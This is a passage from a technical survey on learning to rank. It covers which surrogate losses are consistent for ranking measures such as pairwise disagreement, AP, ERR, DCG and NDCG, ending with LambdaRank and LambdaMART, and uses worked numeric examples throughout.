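Two orders tie for best. Scores of 0, 2 and 1 for items 1, 2 and 3 give the order 2, 3, 1, and scores of 1, 0 and 2 give 3, 1, 2. The average of these two score vectors is 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which gives the worse order 3, 2, 1, with a ranking loss of 0.6. The value of a convex function at the midpoint between two vectors is at most the average of its values at those vectors, so if both vectors nearly minimize a convex expected loss, their average does too. The pairwise logistic loss is minimized at scores of 0, 0.38 and 0.76, which also give the order 3, 2, 1.

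Calauzènes and colleagues' proof turns this into a contradiction for any convex loss:

1. The expected loss is a weighted average of convex functions, so it is convex too. The score vectors whose expected loss is within some small δ of the minimum therefore form a convex set, which contains every point on the line between any two of its members.
2. If the loss is calibrated and δ is small enough, these vectors sort into optimal rankings only, and every optimal ranking appears among them.
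3. Suppose that two optimal rankings disagree about items i and j. Then the set contains a vector in which i scores at least as high as j and another in which j scores at least as high as i. Somewhere on the line between them, the two items tie, and that vector is in the set as well.
4. Every way of breaking the tie must therefore give an optimal ranking.

The second step holds because a calibrated loss must reach its minimum at both rankings when two are optimal. An arbitrarily small change in the label probabilities can make either ranking the only optimal one, and a calibrated loss must then lead to that ranking. Since the lowest loss that a given ranking can reach changes continuously with the probabilities, each ranking must already have been at the minimum before the change.

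In the example, the two best orders disagree about items 1 and 2. If these items tie below item 3, breaking the tie can give either 3, 1, 2, which is optimal, or 3, 2, 1, which is not. If they tie above item 3, neither resulting order is optimal, and if all three items tie, all six orders are possible. No tie satisfies step 4, so no convex loss is calibrated for pairwise disagreement. The same argument works whenever more than two thirds of judges express only the preference for item 3 over item 1.

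The proof for the other two measures uses the "mercury" query, where pages 1 and 2 are about the planet and page 3 is about the metal. If 40% of searchers want the metal, ERR is highest with the metal page between the two planet pages, in the order 1, 3, 2 or 2, 3, 1. These two rankings put the planet pages in opposite orders. But if the planet pages get equal scores, the metal page comes first or last, and ERR falls from 0.450 to 0.400 or 0.442, respectively.

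When 5 in 13 searchers (38.5%) want the metal, expected AP is 0.744 with the metal page first or last and 0.705 with it in the middle. Between a score vector that puts the metal page last and one that puts it first, there is always a vector in which it ties with a planet page, and breaking that tie can put it in the middle. DCG avoids this problem because sorting by expected gain produces every DCG-optimal ranking, including those that differ only in how they break ties.

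### The argument from computational hardness

In 2010, Duchi and colleagues had already given a different reason to expect this result for pairwise disagreement. Finding the order with the lowest expected disagreement is NP-hard, but algorithms can minimize many convex functions in polynomial time. If one of these functions were consistent for pairwise disagreement, minimizing it and sorting the scores would find that order in polynomial time. These surrogates must therefore be inconsistent unless P = NP.

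This argument assumes that P ≠ NP, and it doesn't rule out a convex loss that is itself hard to minimize. It also concerns how computing time grows with the length of the list, so it can't explain a failure with three items, where a computer can check all six orders. Calauzènes and colleagues' proof needs no assumption about computation, and it covers three items.

### Learning more than one number per item

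The theorem assumes that the model gives each item one score and sorts by score. A model could instead output more numbers and use another rule to turn them into a ranking. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (Ramaswamy and Agarwal, 2014) defines the convex calibration dimension of a measure as the smallest number of outputs d for which some convex loss, paired with some rule for turning the outputs into a ranking, is calibrated.

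This number is always finite. If a query has n possible labels, n − 1 functions are enough, because the model can learn the probability of every label and then choose the ranking with the lowest expected loss. With ten documents and yes-or-no labels, that would take 1,023 functions. Ramaswamy and Agarwal proved much tighter bounds for three measures, where r is the number of items:

| Measure | Learned functions needed | With 10 items |
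|---|---|---|
| NDCG | at most r | at most 10 |
| MAP | r(r − 1)/2 − 4 to r(r + 1)/2 | 41 to 55 |
| Pairwise disagreement | r(r − 1)/2 − 2 to r(r − 1)/2 | 43 to 45 |

For pairwise disagreement, a convex method must learn about as many functions as there are pairs. With 100 items, it needs at least 4,948.

For a smooth loss, the reason is that with too few output dimensions, the same output can be optimal for a set of preferences and for its exact reverse. Start with label probabilities for which every net preference is zero, so that all rankings are equally good, and let the d-dimensional output u minimize the expected loss. If the probabilities change, u remains the minimizer as long as the gradient there stays zero, which gives d linear equations in the probabilities. The r(r − 1)/2 net preferences can vary independently, so if d is smaller than that, the probabilities can change in some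 direction that creates net preferences while u stays the minimizer. Changing them in the opposite direction reverses all those preferences, and u is still the minimizer. The rule that turns outputs into rankings would then have to turn u into a ranking that is best for both sets of preferences, but reversing the preferences makes the best rankings the worst.

For five or more items, both lower bounds in the table exceed the number of items. A convex loss with one score per item therefore cannot be consistent, whatever rule turns the scores into a ranking, whereas Calauzènes and colleagues' theorem rules out consistency only when the ranking comes from sorting the scores. For three or four items, the lower bounds are too small to add anything. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner later developed a general tool, in *Unifying lower bounds on prediction dimension of convex surrogates*, that recovers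 earlier lower bounds of this kind and tightens some of them.

### Easy training, hard sorting

A method with enough functions does exist. Ramaswamy, Agarwal and Tewari, in *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Low-Rank Loss Matrices*, start from measures whose loss for ranking t under label y can be written as

ℓ(y, t) = α_y1 β_t1 + … + α_yd β_td + c

where the α values depend only on the label, the β values only on the ranking, and c is a constant. The model learns d functions u_1, …, u_d by least squares, with the α values as targets. The squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets, so with unlimited data each function gives the expected α value. The system then chooses the ranking with the smallest sum of u_i β_ti, which is the expected loss apart from the constant. The method is therefore consistent for every distribution of labels.

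For AP, the targets are y_i y_j divided by the number of relevant items, for each pair of items, including each item paired with itself. Each target adds to AP its value divided by the position of the lower-ranked item in the pair. If 40% of searchers want the metal, the learned values are 0.3 for each planet page with itself, 0.3 for the two planet pages together, 0.4 for the metal page with itself, and 0 for the other pairs. Putting the metal page first then gives an expected AP of 0.4/1 + 0.3/2 + 0.3/3 + 0.3/3 = 0.75, the highest of any order.

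Training is an ordinary regression, but prediction requires a search through the possible rankings, of which there are 3.6 million for ten items. For pairwise disagreement, this search is the NP-hard problem of finding the order that violates the least total weight of preferences. For AP, it is a quadratic assignment problem, in which the value of putting an item in one position depends on where the others go. Most problems of this type are NP-hard, and Ramaswamy and colleagues conjecture that this one is too.

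Some other measures need only one regression per item, followed by sorting. One is precision@q, the share of the top q items that are relevant, for which the regression targets are the yes-or-no labels. Another is expected rank utility, which recommender systems use for short lists. It discounts each item's value exponentially with its position.

*A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2019) extends the same two-step method from squared loss to other smooth convex losses, including logistic ones, as long as the best output determines the averages that the search needs. Hinge losses don't meet this condition. One trained model can be used for several measures that depend on the same averages, because only the search step has to change.

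### When a simple sort is enough

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found conditions under which an easy second step is enough. For pairwise disagreement, the system can draw an arrow for each learned net preference and delete the weakest arrows until no cycle remains. The resulting order is correct in the limit whenever the true net preferences contain no cycle. Duchi and colleagues' 2013 loss on net preferences has a similar guarantee but needs many judgments of the same query, while Ramaswamy and colleagues' method can learn from one judgment at a time.

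In the three-item example above, the net preferences form a cycle (1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1), so neither guarantee applies. The arrow method still finds one of the two best orders, because it deletes one of the two arrows with weight 0.2 and keeps the one with weight 0.6.

For AP, a simple alternative is to fit a score for each item by least squares to its label divided by the number of relevant items, then sort by these scores. This is consistent if the gap between two items' scores is always large enough to outweigh any advantage the lower-scoring item gains from being relevant together with other items. In the "mercury" example, this condition holds when the share of searchers who want the metal is below one third or at least one half. Between these values, the method puts the metal page first, which is best only when the share is above 38.5%.

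### How far an inconsistent loss can be trusted

A calibrated loss must find the correct order for every distribution of labels, so a loss that fails on even one distribution is not calibrated, however rare that distribution is and however little the failure reduces accuracy. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, measured how large this reduction can be for one convex loss.

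They used the transfer function for rankings described earlier. It is positive for every excess ranking loss above zero if the surrogate loss is consistent, but for an inconsistent loss it can be zero up to some value η and positive above η. In that case, minimizing the surrogate loss guarantees a ranking loss at most η above its minimum.

Their surrogate predicts the AP of every possible ranking by least squares. If it could predict each ranking's AP freely, it would be consistent, but finding the ranking with the highest predicted AP would be hard. They restrict the prediction for a ranking to a sum over items of θ_i divided by the item's position, where θ_i is a learned score. Sorting the items by θ then gives the ranking with the highest predicted AP, but the loss is no longer consistent.

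Struminsky and colleagues calculated that η is about 0.08 for lists of five items. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the expected AP is then at most about 0.08 below the best achievable, whatever the distribution of labels. This guarantee weakens as lists get longer, because η grows with the number of items. Struminsky and colleagues also proved a general lower bound on the transfer function that remains informative for inconsistent losses, where an earlier bound was always zero.

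If an error somewhat larger than η is acceptable, the restricted surrogate may also need fewer training steps than the consistent one, even though it is inconsistent. Struminsky and colleagues extend a framework that Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017) introduced in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*. In this framework, the number of training steps sufficient to reach a given accuracy falls as the transfer function grows. Beyond η, the lower bound on the restricted surrogate's transfer function rises faster than the bound for the consistent surrogate.

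The "mercury" example shows how much the size of the error depends on the loss. The metal page belongs first if more than 38.5% of searchers want the metal, and last otherwise. Working out the best scores for three convex losses gives:

| Loss | Puts the metal page first above | Share wanting the metal for which the order is wrong | Largest loss of AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | 50% | 38.5% to 50% | 0.125 |
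| Least squares on label divided by number of relevant items | 33.3% | 33.3% to 38.5% | 0.056 |
| Struminsky and colleagues' restricted surrogate | 37.3% | 37.3% to 38.5% | 0.012 |

All three losses are inconsistent for AP, but the largest error of the first is about ten times that of the last. This comparison covers only one family of label distributions and three items, so it doesn't rank the losses in general. The 0.08 limit on error applies only to the restricted surrogate, not to the pairwise logistic loss.

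### Non-convex losses

The proof that no convex loss works uses convexity in its first step, so it doesn't apply to non-convex losses, such as smooth approximations of AP. Calauzènes and colleagues suggested studying whether such losses can be calibrated. Giving up convexity in the scores is also less of a drawback for a neural network than for a linear model, because the network's loss is already non-convex in its weights.

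*On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier) characterizes the measures for which regression followed by sorting is consistent, and proves that if any convex loss is consistent for a measure, some regression is too. When regression is not consistent, any consistent surrogate must therefore be non-convex, and for some distributions, every such surrogate has non-trivial local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. The optimal scoring function is also discontinuous for these distributions, even if the underlying data distribution is regular.

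For example, the share of searchers who want the metal might rise gradually with the season, and the model might take the date as an input. Under AP, the metal page should stay last until the share reaches 38.5% and then move straight to first. If the scores changed continuously, the three pages would have to tie at that point, and breaking the tie at random would sometimes put the metal page in the middle, the worst place for it. The optimal scores therefore have to jump, and a neural network whose output changes smoothly with its input can only approximate that jump.

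## Which losses, pairwise or listwise, are right for NDCG?

Many convex losses are consistent for NDCG, including pointwise, pairwise and listwise ones, but none is consistent for AP or ERR. The consistent losses all weight each item by its gain divided by the best possible DCG for that label. The standard pairwise logistic loss, ListNet and ListMLE use other weights, so each can give the wrong order for NDCG even with unlimited data.

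### DCG and expected gain

DCG, which leaves out the division, is simpler. It multiplies each item's gain, 2^l − 1 for grade l, by a discount c_k = 1/log2(1 + k) that depends only on the position k. The expected DCG of an order is therefore the sum of each position's discount times the expected gain of the item there. Swapping the items in positions 1 and 2 changes it by

(c_1 − c_2) × (expected gain of the lower item − expected gain of the upper item)

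Swapping the items at any two positions raises the expected score whenever the lower-ranked item has the larger expected gain. Cossock and Zhang, in *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*, conclude that the best order sorts items by expected gain. This holds however the labels depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the expected values of its terms.

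Least squares with the observed gains as targets learns these expected gains, so regression followed by sorting is consistent for DCG. If f_i is the predicted gain of item i and e_i its expected gain, Cossock and Zhang's bound is

excess DCG loss ≤ √(2 Σ c_k²) × √(Σ (f_i − e_i)²)

For ten items, the first factor is 2.23. If every prediction is off by 0.1, the second factor is 0.32, and the DCG is at most 0.71 below the best possible. A list of ten relevant items has a DCG of 4.54, so the guarantee is loose.

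The bound treats all items alike, although an error on a poor item does no harm unless it moves the item towards the top. Cossock and Zhang illustrate this with three items, discounts of 2, 1 and 0, and expected gains of 1, 1 and 0. The loss of DCG is at most the errors on the two good items plus twice the error on the bad one. They therefore propose a regression that fits the best items closely and penalizes the others only for scoring too high. Yahoo used a variation of it to tune its search engine.

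Cossock and Zhang also warn that pairwise training may miss the best order when grades are noisy. For example, suppose page 1 has grade 2 (a gain of 3) with probability 0.4 and grade 0 otherwise, while page 2 always has grade 1 (a gain of 1). The expected gains are 1.2 and 1, so page 1 belongs first. But page 2 has the higher grade 60% of the time, so the pairwise logistic loss ranks it first. Weighting each pair by the difference in gain fixes this example, because page 1 then has a total weight of 0.8, against 0.6 for page 2.

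Such weights don't help in the earlier news tags example, where all the gain differences are 1. Pairwise logistic training still ranks "sport" above "business", which is wrong for DCG, NDCG and AUC.

### What normalization changes

NDCG divides the DCG of each label by Z, the best DCG possible for that label. Since Z doesn't depend on the order chosen, we can divide each item's gain by it and apply the same swapping argument. The best order for NDCG sorts items by expected normalized gain, the average of (2^l − 1)/Z.

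Suppose that 40% of the people who type a query want only page A, and the other 60% want pages B, C and D. The expected gains are 0.40 for A and 0.60 for each of the others. For the people who want only A, Z is 1. For the others, Z is 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131, so each of their three pages has a normalized gain of 0.469. The expected normalized gains are 0.40 for A and 0.6 × 0.469 = 0.28 for B, C and D. DCG therefore puts B first and NDCG puts A first:

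| Order | Expected DCG | Expected NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, A | **1.451** | 0.772 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.337 | **0.840** |

The normalization also makes the correct order of two pages depend on the rest of the list. If the search engine retrieves only A and B, Z is 1 for everyone, the normalized gains are 0.40 and 0.60, and B belongs above A. Adding C and D reverses that order under NDCG but not under DCG. A model that computes each page's score from the query and that page alone gives A and B the same scores in both lists, so it orders them wrongly in one of the lists.

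Which page belongs first also depends on the cutoff. NDCG@1 counts only the top result, so Z is 1 whichever pages a person wants, and B belongs first. With a cutoff of two, Z is 1.631 for the people who want three pages, which lowers B's expected normalized gain to 0.37, so A belongs first again.

### ListNet and ListMLE

Cao, Qin and colleagues, in *Learning to Rank*, introduced ListNet because pairwise methods ignore the fact that ranking is a prediction about a whole list. ListNet turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

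p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

and turns the grades into target probabilities q_i in the same way, with l_i in place of s_i. The loss is the cross-entropy between them:

−Σ_i q_i log p_i

With noisy grades, ListNet's expected loss is lowest when each p_i equals the average of its target q_i, so ListNet sorts items by these averages.

ListMLE uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to complete rankings. The model fills the positions from the top, choosing each time among the remaining items with softmax probabilities. If σ(k) is the item in position k of a list of n items, the probability of the whole ranking is

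P(σ) = ∏_k exp(s_σ(k)) / (exp(s_σ(k)) + exp(s_σ(k+1)) + … + exp(s_σ(n)))

The loss is −log P(σ) for the ranking in the training data. With two items, this is the pairwise logistic loss.

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, introduced ListMLE and proved that it, the ListNet loss and a loss based on cosine similarity are consistent with respect to the 0–1 error on the whole ranking. This error is 0 if the predicted ranking matches the label exactly and 1 otherwise, so swapping the last two of ten items gives the same error as reversing the list.

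The theorem also requires a condition on the noise. There must be an order of the items in which, for each item i and the next item j, any ranking that puts i above j is more probable than the same ranking with i and j swapped. The proof swaps scores, like the proof for Lan and colleagues' condition.

Without the condition, ListMLE can miss the most probable ranking. Suppose 40% of judges rank three items 1, 2, 3, another 35% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 2, 1. The best ListMLE scores are 0, 1.06 and 0.33, which give the order 2, 3, 1. The order 1, 2, 3 has the lowest 0–1 error, even though 60% of the judges put item 1 last. ListMLE's order is arguably better here, and it also minimizes pairwise disagreement.

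Xia and colleagues also preferred ListMLE to ListNet because of the shape of its loss. With two items graded 1 and 0, ListNet's target probability for the better item is 0.73, so its loss is lowest when that item leads by exactly 1 point. The loss is 1.09 when the better item leads by 4 points, which is higher than the 0.84 when it trails by half a point. ListMLE's loss always falls as the lead grows. *Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking* later defined the error using only the top k positions, since the top results in search matter much more than the rest.

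### Why NDCG consistency needs normalized gains

Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, found that several common listwise losses are inconsistent for NDCG and showed how to change them. The reason is visible in the A, B, C, D example if we vary the share of people who want only A. NDCG puts A first when this share is above 31.9%, and DCG does so when it is above 50%. Working out the best scores for several losses gives:

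| Loss | Puts A first above |
|---|---|
| ListMLE, with tied items in random order | 59.1% |
| Pairwise logistic, relevant against irrelevant | 50% |
| Softmax cross-entropy on gains | 50% |
| ListNet, with targets from grades of 1 and 0 | 38.4% |
| Softmax cross-entropy on gains divided by their sum | 25% |
| Softmax cross-entropy on gains divided by Z | **31.9%** |

Only the last loss always agrees with NDCG. ListNet is right when 40% of people want A and wrong when 35% do. ListMLE needs the largest share of people wanting A before it ranks A first, because its loss has a term for every position. Someone who wants B, C and D contributes three successive choices against A, while someone who wants A contributes only one in its favour.

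The four softmax losses in the table, counting ListNet, have the same form and differ only in their targets. Cossock and Zhang's reduction to classification also shows this. For each label, it draws one item with probability proportional to its gain, treats that item as the correct class, and trains a classifier on this example with some weight. If the weight is the total gain, the classifier's class probabilities sort the items as DCG requires. For NDCG, the weight is the total gain divided by Z. A person who wants B, C and D then counts 3 times as much under DCG as one who wants A, and 1.41 times as much under NDCG. Dividing the gains by their sum gives everyone a weight of 1, which is wrong for both metrics.

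According to *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures (2013)*, Ravikumar and colleagues also showed that, under a slightly stronger notion of consistency, every NDCG-consistent surrogate has to be a Bregman divergence. Such a divergence measures how far a convex function F lies above its tangent:

D(t, r) = F(t) − F(r) − ∇F(r) · (t − r)

Here t is the vector of targets, and r is the model's prediction, which must put the items in the same order as the scores. If t is random with average m, then

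E[D(t, r)] = E[F(t)] − F(m) + D(m, r)

Only the last term depends on the prediction, and it is zero when r = m, so the best prediction is the average target. If F is the sum of squares, D is the squared error. If F is Σ t_i log t_i and the targets sum to one, D is the softmax cross-entropy apart from a term that doesn't depend on the scores. With normalized gains as targets, sorting by the average target gives the right order for NDCG. ListNet's loss also fits this form, but its targets are exponentials of the grades, and sorting by their averages can give a different order.

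### A pairwise loss that works

The pairwise logistic loss fails on the news tags because it omits pairs of equally relevant items. Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision*, compare every item with every other item instead, and weight the items rather than the pairs:

Σ_i w_i Σ_j φ(s_i − s_j)

The weight w_i is the item's gain for DCG and its normalized gain for NDCG. When an editor chooses both "sport" and "football", the loss now pushes each above the other with equal weight, which keeps "sport" from moving ever further ahead of "football".

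Averaging this loss over noisy labels replaces each w_i with its expected value and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. The average of the usual pairwise loss instead depends on how often each item's grade exceeds each other item's, and these frequencies can't in general be reduced to one number per item.

When φ is the logistic function, the terms for items i and j are those of a Bradley–Terry comparison in which i beats j with probability E[w_i] / (E[w_i] + E[w_j]). As with independent yes-or-no labels, a single set of scores is then best for every pair at once, and here item i's score is log E[w_i]. For the news tags with DCG weights, the scores are 0.81 for "business", 0.69 for "sport" and 0 for "football", which puts the tags in the correct order.

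Usunier and Calauzènes list losses of several types that all work when given the right weights. The best scores below follow from setting the slope of each expected loss to zero, with λ as a positive constant chosen in advance:

| Type | Loss | Best score for item i |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, squared | Σ_i (s_i − w_i)² | E[w_i] |
| Pointwise, logistic | Σ_i [w_i log(1 + exp(−s_i)) + λ log(1 + exp(s_i))] | log E[w_i] − log λ |
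| Pairwise, logistic | Σ_i w_i Σ_j log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))) | log E[w_i] + constant |
| Listwise, softmax | −Σ_i w_i log p_i | log E[w_i] + constant |

With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, all four losses give the same ranking. In practice, they differ when an item's expected weight is zero. Its best score is then minus infinity, because of the logarithm, for every loss except the squared loss. Buffoni and colleagues avoid infinite scores by requiring φ to become flat at some positive score difference, as the squared hinge loss does.

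A loss is order-preserving if, for any random non-negative weights, its minimum exists and gives a higher score to any item with a higher expected weight. A standardization function is a rule that turns labels into suitable weights. Any order-preserving loss is consistent for a measure that has a standardization function. If the loss is also convex and treats all items alike, it can be consistent only if the measure has such a function.

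This framework covers more than NDCG. For pairwise disagreement under Duchi and colleagues' low-noise condition, the weight is an item's net wins plus a constant that keeps it non-negative. With this weight, the pairwise loss above is consistent, although ordinary convex pairwise losses are not. For the 0–1 error under Xia and colleagues' condition, the weight can be the number of positions from the item's place to the bottom of the list. *Calibration and Regret Bounds for Order-Preserving Surrogate Losses in Learning to Rank* (Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, 2013) added bounds on the excess error for several measures similar to DCG.

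In Buffoni and colleagues' experiments on Yahoo search data, the new loss beat the plain pairwise loss, but its advantage nearly disappeared when they added the usual heuristic weights to the plain loss.

### Which measures allow sorting by an expected value

Whether suitable weights exist depends on the measure. Usunier and Calauzènes call the weight a utility. They show that a measure has one exactly when, for every distribution of labels, any best ranking can be turned into any other best ranking by swapping neighbours, one pair at a time, without passing through a worse one.

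When 40% of people searching for "mercury" want the metal, the two best orders for ERR are 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. Swapping any two adjacent items in either order makes it worse, so ERR has no utility function. DCG meets the condition because swapping two items in a best ranking keeps it best only if their expected gains are equal or their positions have equal discounts.

When a utility exists, Usunier and Calauzènes give a formula for it that uses only the measure. The utility of item i under a label is the sum of the measure over all rankings that put i first. In the A, B, C, D example, the average NDCG of the rankings with A first is 0.840, and it is 0.783 for those with B first, so A belongs first, as before. Their utilities for common measures are:

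| Measure | Utility of item i |
|---|---|
| Precision@K | 1 if relevant, 0 if not |
| AUC | 1/M if relevant, 0 if not, where M is the number of mixed pairs |
| DCG | 2^l − 1 |
| NDCG | (2^l − 1)/Z |
| Spearman's rank correlation | number of items ranked below i |
| AP, ERR, pairwise disagreement | none |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how close a predicted ranking is to a judge's complete ranking, using the squared differences between positions. An item's utility under this measure is the number of other items it beats, so the best order sorts items by their average number of wins, which is the same as sorting by win rate. Pairwise logistic training finds this order when every pair counts equally. If each label is a complete ranking, the pairwise logistic loss is therefore consistent for Spearman's measure, although it isn't consistent for pairwise disagreement.

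A utility also makes the best ranking easier to find. From any starting order, a series of neighbour swaps leads to the best one without lowering the expected measure. For ERR, Usunier and Calauzènes drew random label distributions over eight items. Nearly 70% of the distributions had more than one ranking that no single neighbour swap could improve, and some had as many as 23.

Regression can handle any measure that another convex loss can, so Usunier and Calauzènes argue that the reason to choose a more elaborate convex loss should be better results from limited data, not a better fit to the measure.

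### Softmax losses with very many items

Recommender systems may have millions of items to rank, and the softmax loss needs a sum over all of them. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (Pu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logarithm of that sum with a Taylor expansion, which makes the loss quadratic. Alternating least squares, which solves for the user and item parameters in turn, can then train the model faster than gradient descent. Minimizing the quadratic loss still ranks items by expected weight. If t_i is item i's share of the total expected weight and N is the number of items, the second-order expansion around equal scores is lowest when each score s_i equals the average score plus N t_i − 1, which increases with t_i.

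The paper has NDCG in its title, but its consistency result is for DCG with binary relevance. The two measures give the same order if the number of relevant items for a query is always the same, for instance when each user buys exactly one product. Otherwise they can differ, as they do for A and B.

Pu and colleagues also cite a bound by Bruch and colleagues that links the softmax loss to NDCG. Suppose a query has one relevant item, ranked at position r. At least r items, including this one, score at least as high as it does, so its softmax probability is at most 1/r. The query's NDCG is 1/log2(1 + r), which is at least 1/r. The softmax loss is therefore never below −log NDCG, and reducing it raises the guaranteed minimum NDCG. But such a bound is weaker than consistency. Convex upper bounds on the AP error, for example, are inconsistent for AP.

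Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Is Softmax Loss all you need?*, compare the softmax loss with its relatives, again for yes-or-no labels and DCG:

| Loss | How it differs from softmax | Consistent for DCG? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax, α-entmax | Give low-scoring items a probability of exactly zero | Yes |
| Sampled softmax, noise contrastive estimation | Use a random sample of the irrelevant items | Only as the sample grows |
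| Hierarchical softmax | Predicts a path through a tree of items | No |
| Taylor expansion | Uses a squared loss | Yes |

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. With scores of 2, 1.5, 0.2 and 0, the threshold is 1.25 and the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The tie at zero doesn't affect consistency, because at the minimum only items with no expected gain have zero probability, and their order doesn't matter. Training is slower, though, because irrelevant items with zero probability receive no gradient.

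These results also depend on the targets. Softmax sorts by expected gain when the loss sums −log p_i over the relevant items. Sparsemax needs targets that sum to one, and if we get them by dividing each label vector by its number of relevant items, people who want one item count as much as people who want three. In the A, B, C, D example, A then comes first whenever more than 25% of people want it, but the best order for DCG puts A first only when more than 50% do. Weighting each label vector's loss by its number of relevant items restores the correct order for DCG.

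### From one measure to another

A team may also choose a model using one measure but care about another. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, ask how large the excess error in one measure can be when the excess error in another is small. They assume that relevance is binary and that the items in each list are drawn independently from one population.

Under these assumptions, sorting items by their probability of relevance is optimal for AUC, NDCG and MAP. With the labels of all other items fixed, the order of two items matters only if exactly one of them is relevant, and each measure is then higher with the relevant item on top. So, as with AUC alone, the item with the higher probability of relevance should go first. Minimizing the ordinary pairwise logistic loss gives this order, so the loss is consistent for NDCG in this setting, and even for AP.

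Pu and colleagues find that, away from the optimum, a small excess error in NDCG or MAP strongly limits the excess error in AUC, but a small excess error in AUC only weakly limits the excess error in NDCG or MAP. If one document in a list of 100 is relevant and a model ranks it second, the model's AUC is only 0.01 below the maximum, but its NDCG is 0.37 below. A model whose NDCG is less than 0.37 below the maximum must rank the relevant document first, so its AUC is perfect. Accuracy gives no useful guarantee for either measure, since it ignores the order of items on the same side of the threshold.

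They also prove that a model that is optimal for the full NDCG is optimal for NDCG@k, though not the reverse. Both this result and the one for AUC can fail when labels depend on each other. In the A, B, C, D example, the best order for NDCG is A, B, C, D. Its expected AUC and expected NDCG@1 are both 0.4, while the best possible value for each is 0.6.

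## What do LambdaRank and LambdaMART optimize?

The consistent losses for NDCG weight items by their labels alone. LambdaRank, which Burges and colleagues introduced in 2006, weights each pair by how much NDCG would change if the two items were swapped, so its weights also depend on the current order of the list. LambdaMART uses the same weighting with decision trees, and a combination of LambdaMART models won Track 1 of the 2010 Yahoo! challenge. Neither method minimizes a fixed convex loss. When labels are noisy, LambdaRank can converge to the wrong order for NDCG even with unlimited data.

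Burges explains the motivation with a list that has two relevant documents, in places 1 and 15. The second is below 13 irrelevant documents, so the list has 13 pairwise errors. Moving the relevant documents to places 4 and 10 reduces the errors to 11, so a loss that counts pairwise errors favours the move, but NDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44.

### From pairs to forces

Take a pair in which item i is more relevant than item j. The gradient of RankNet's loss pushes s_i up and s_j down by the same amount, 1 / (1 + exp(s_i − s_j)), which is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. LambdaRank multiplies this push by the size of the change in NDCG:

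λ_ij = |ΔNDCG_ij| / (1 + exp(s_i − s_j))

|ΔNDCG_ij| = (1/Z) × |2^(l_i) − 2^(l_j)| × |1/log2(1 + r_i) − 1/log2(1 + r_j)|

l is an item's grade, r is its position in the current order, and Z is the best possible DCG. The total force on an item is the sum of the upward pushes from less relevant items minus the sum of the downward pushes from more relevant ones. Training needs only this total for each item, so it can update the model once per query instead of once per pair. Burges reports that this cut RankNet's training time from nearly quadratic to nearly linear in the number of documents per query.

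The four-document list from the first section has the labels relevant, not relevant, relevant, not relevant, and the scores 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Its four pairs give:

| Places of the relevant and irrelevant document | Change in NDCG if swapped | RankNet push | LambdaRank push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.226 | 0.378 | 0.085 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.349 | 0.182 | 0.064 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.080 | 0.622 | 0.050 |
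| 3 and 4 | 0.043 | 0.378 | 0.016 |

RankNet pushes the third document up with a total force of 1.00 and the first with 0.56. LambdaRank pushes the third up with only 0.066 and the first with 0.149, although the third is the misplaced one. Correcting the third document's position would raise NDCG by 0.080, but moving the relevant document out of first place would lower it by at least 0.226.

Because of this emphasis on the top, a highly relevant document can get a smaller upward push than a less relevant one, as Marcuzzi, Lucchese and Orlando (2023) found in *LambdaRank Gradients are Incoherent*. Suppose a list of 20 documents has a grade 1 document first, a grade 2 document last and 18 irrelevant ones between them. If all the scores are nearly equal, as they are early in training, the upward push is 1.47 on the grade 1 document and 0.92 on the grade 2 document. Marcuzzi and colleagues' corrections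 made such cases less frequent and improved NDCG.

### LambdaMART step by step

A regression tree sorts items into groups, called leaves, by asking yes-or-no questions about their features, and it gives every item in a leaf the same value. Boosting adds up many such trees, each of which corrects the total so far. Since each new tree only needs a target number for every item, the forces can serve as the targets. Burges gives the algorithm as follows, with ρ_ij as RankNet's push for a pair:

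1. Give every item a starting score, which is either zero or the score from an existing model.
2. Sort each query's items by score and compute the force λ_i on each item.
3. For each item, compute w_i, the sum of |ΔNDCG_ij| ρ_ij (1 − ρ_ij) over its pairs. This is the rate at which the force changes as the item's score changes.
4. Fit a tree with L leaves to the forces by least squares, using the items of all queries together.
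5. Set the value of each leaf to the sum of its λ_i divided by the sum of its w_i.
6. Add the leaf's value, multiplied by a learning rate η, to the score of every item in the leaf.
7. Return to step 2 until there are N trees.

Step 5 is a Newton step. If the force kept weakening at its current rate, this change in score would bring the leaf's total force to zero.

In the four-document example, suppose the first tree separates the relevant documents from the irrelevant ones. The leaf values are then 1.60 and −1.60. With η = 0.1, the scores become 2.16, 1.34, 1.16 and 0.34, and a second tree with the same split moves the third document above the second.

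LambdaRank updates all of a neural network's parameters after each query. LambdaMART sets only a few parameters at a time but uses all the data to choose them, so it can make a tree split that lowers NDCG for some queries if total NDCG across all queries improves.

### Is there a loss behind the forces?

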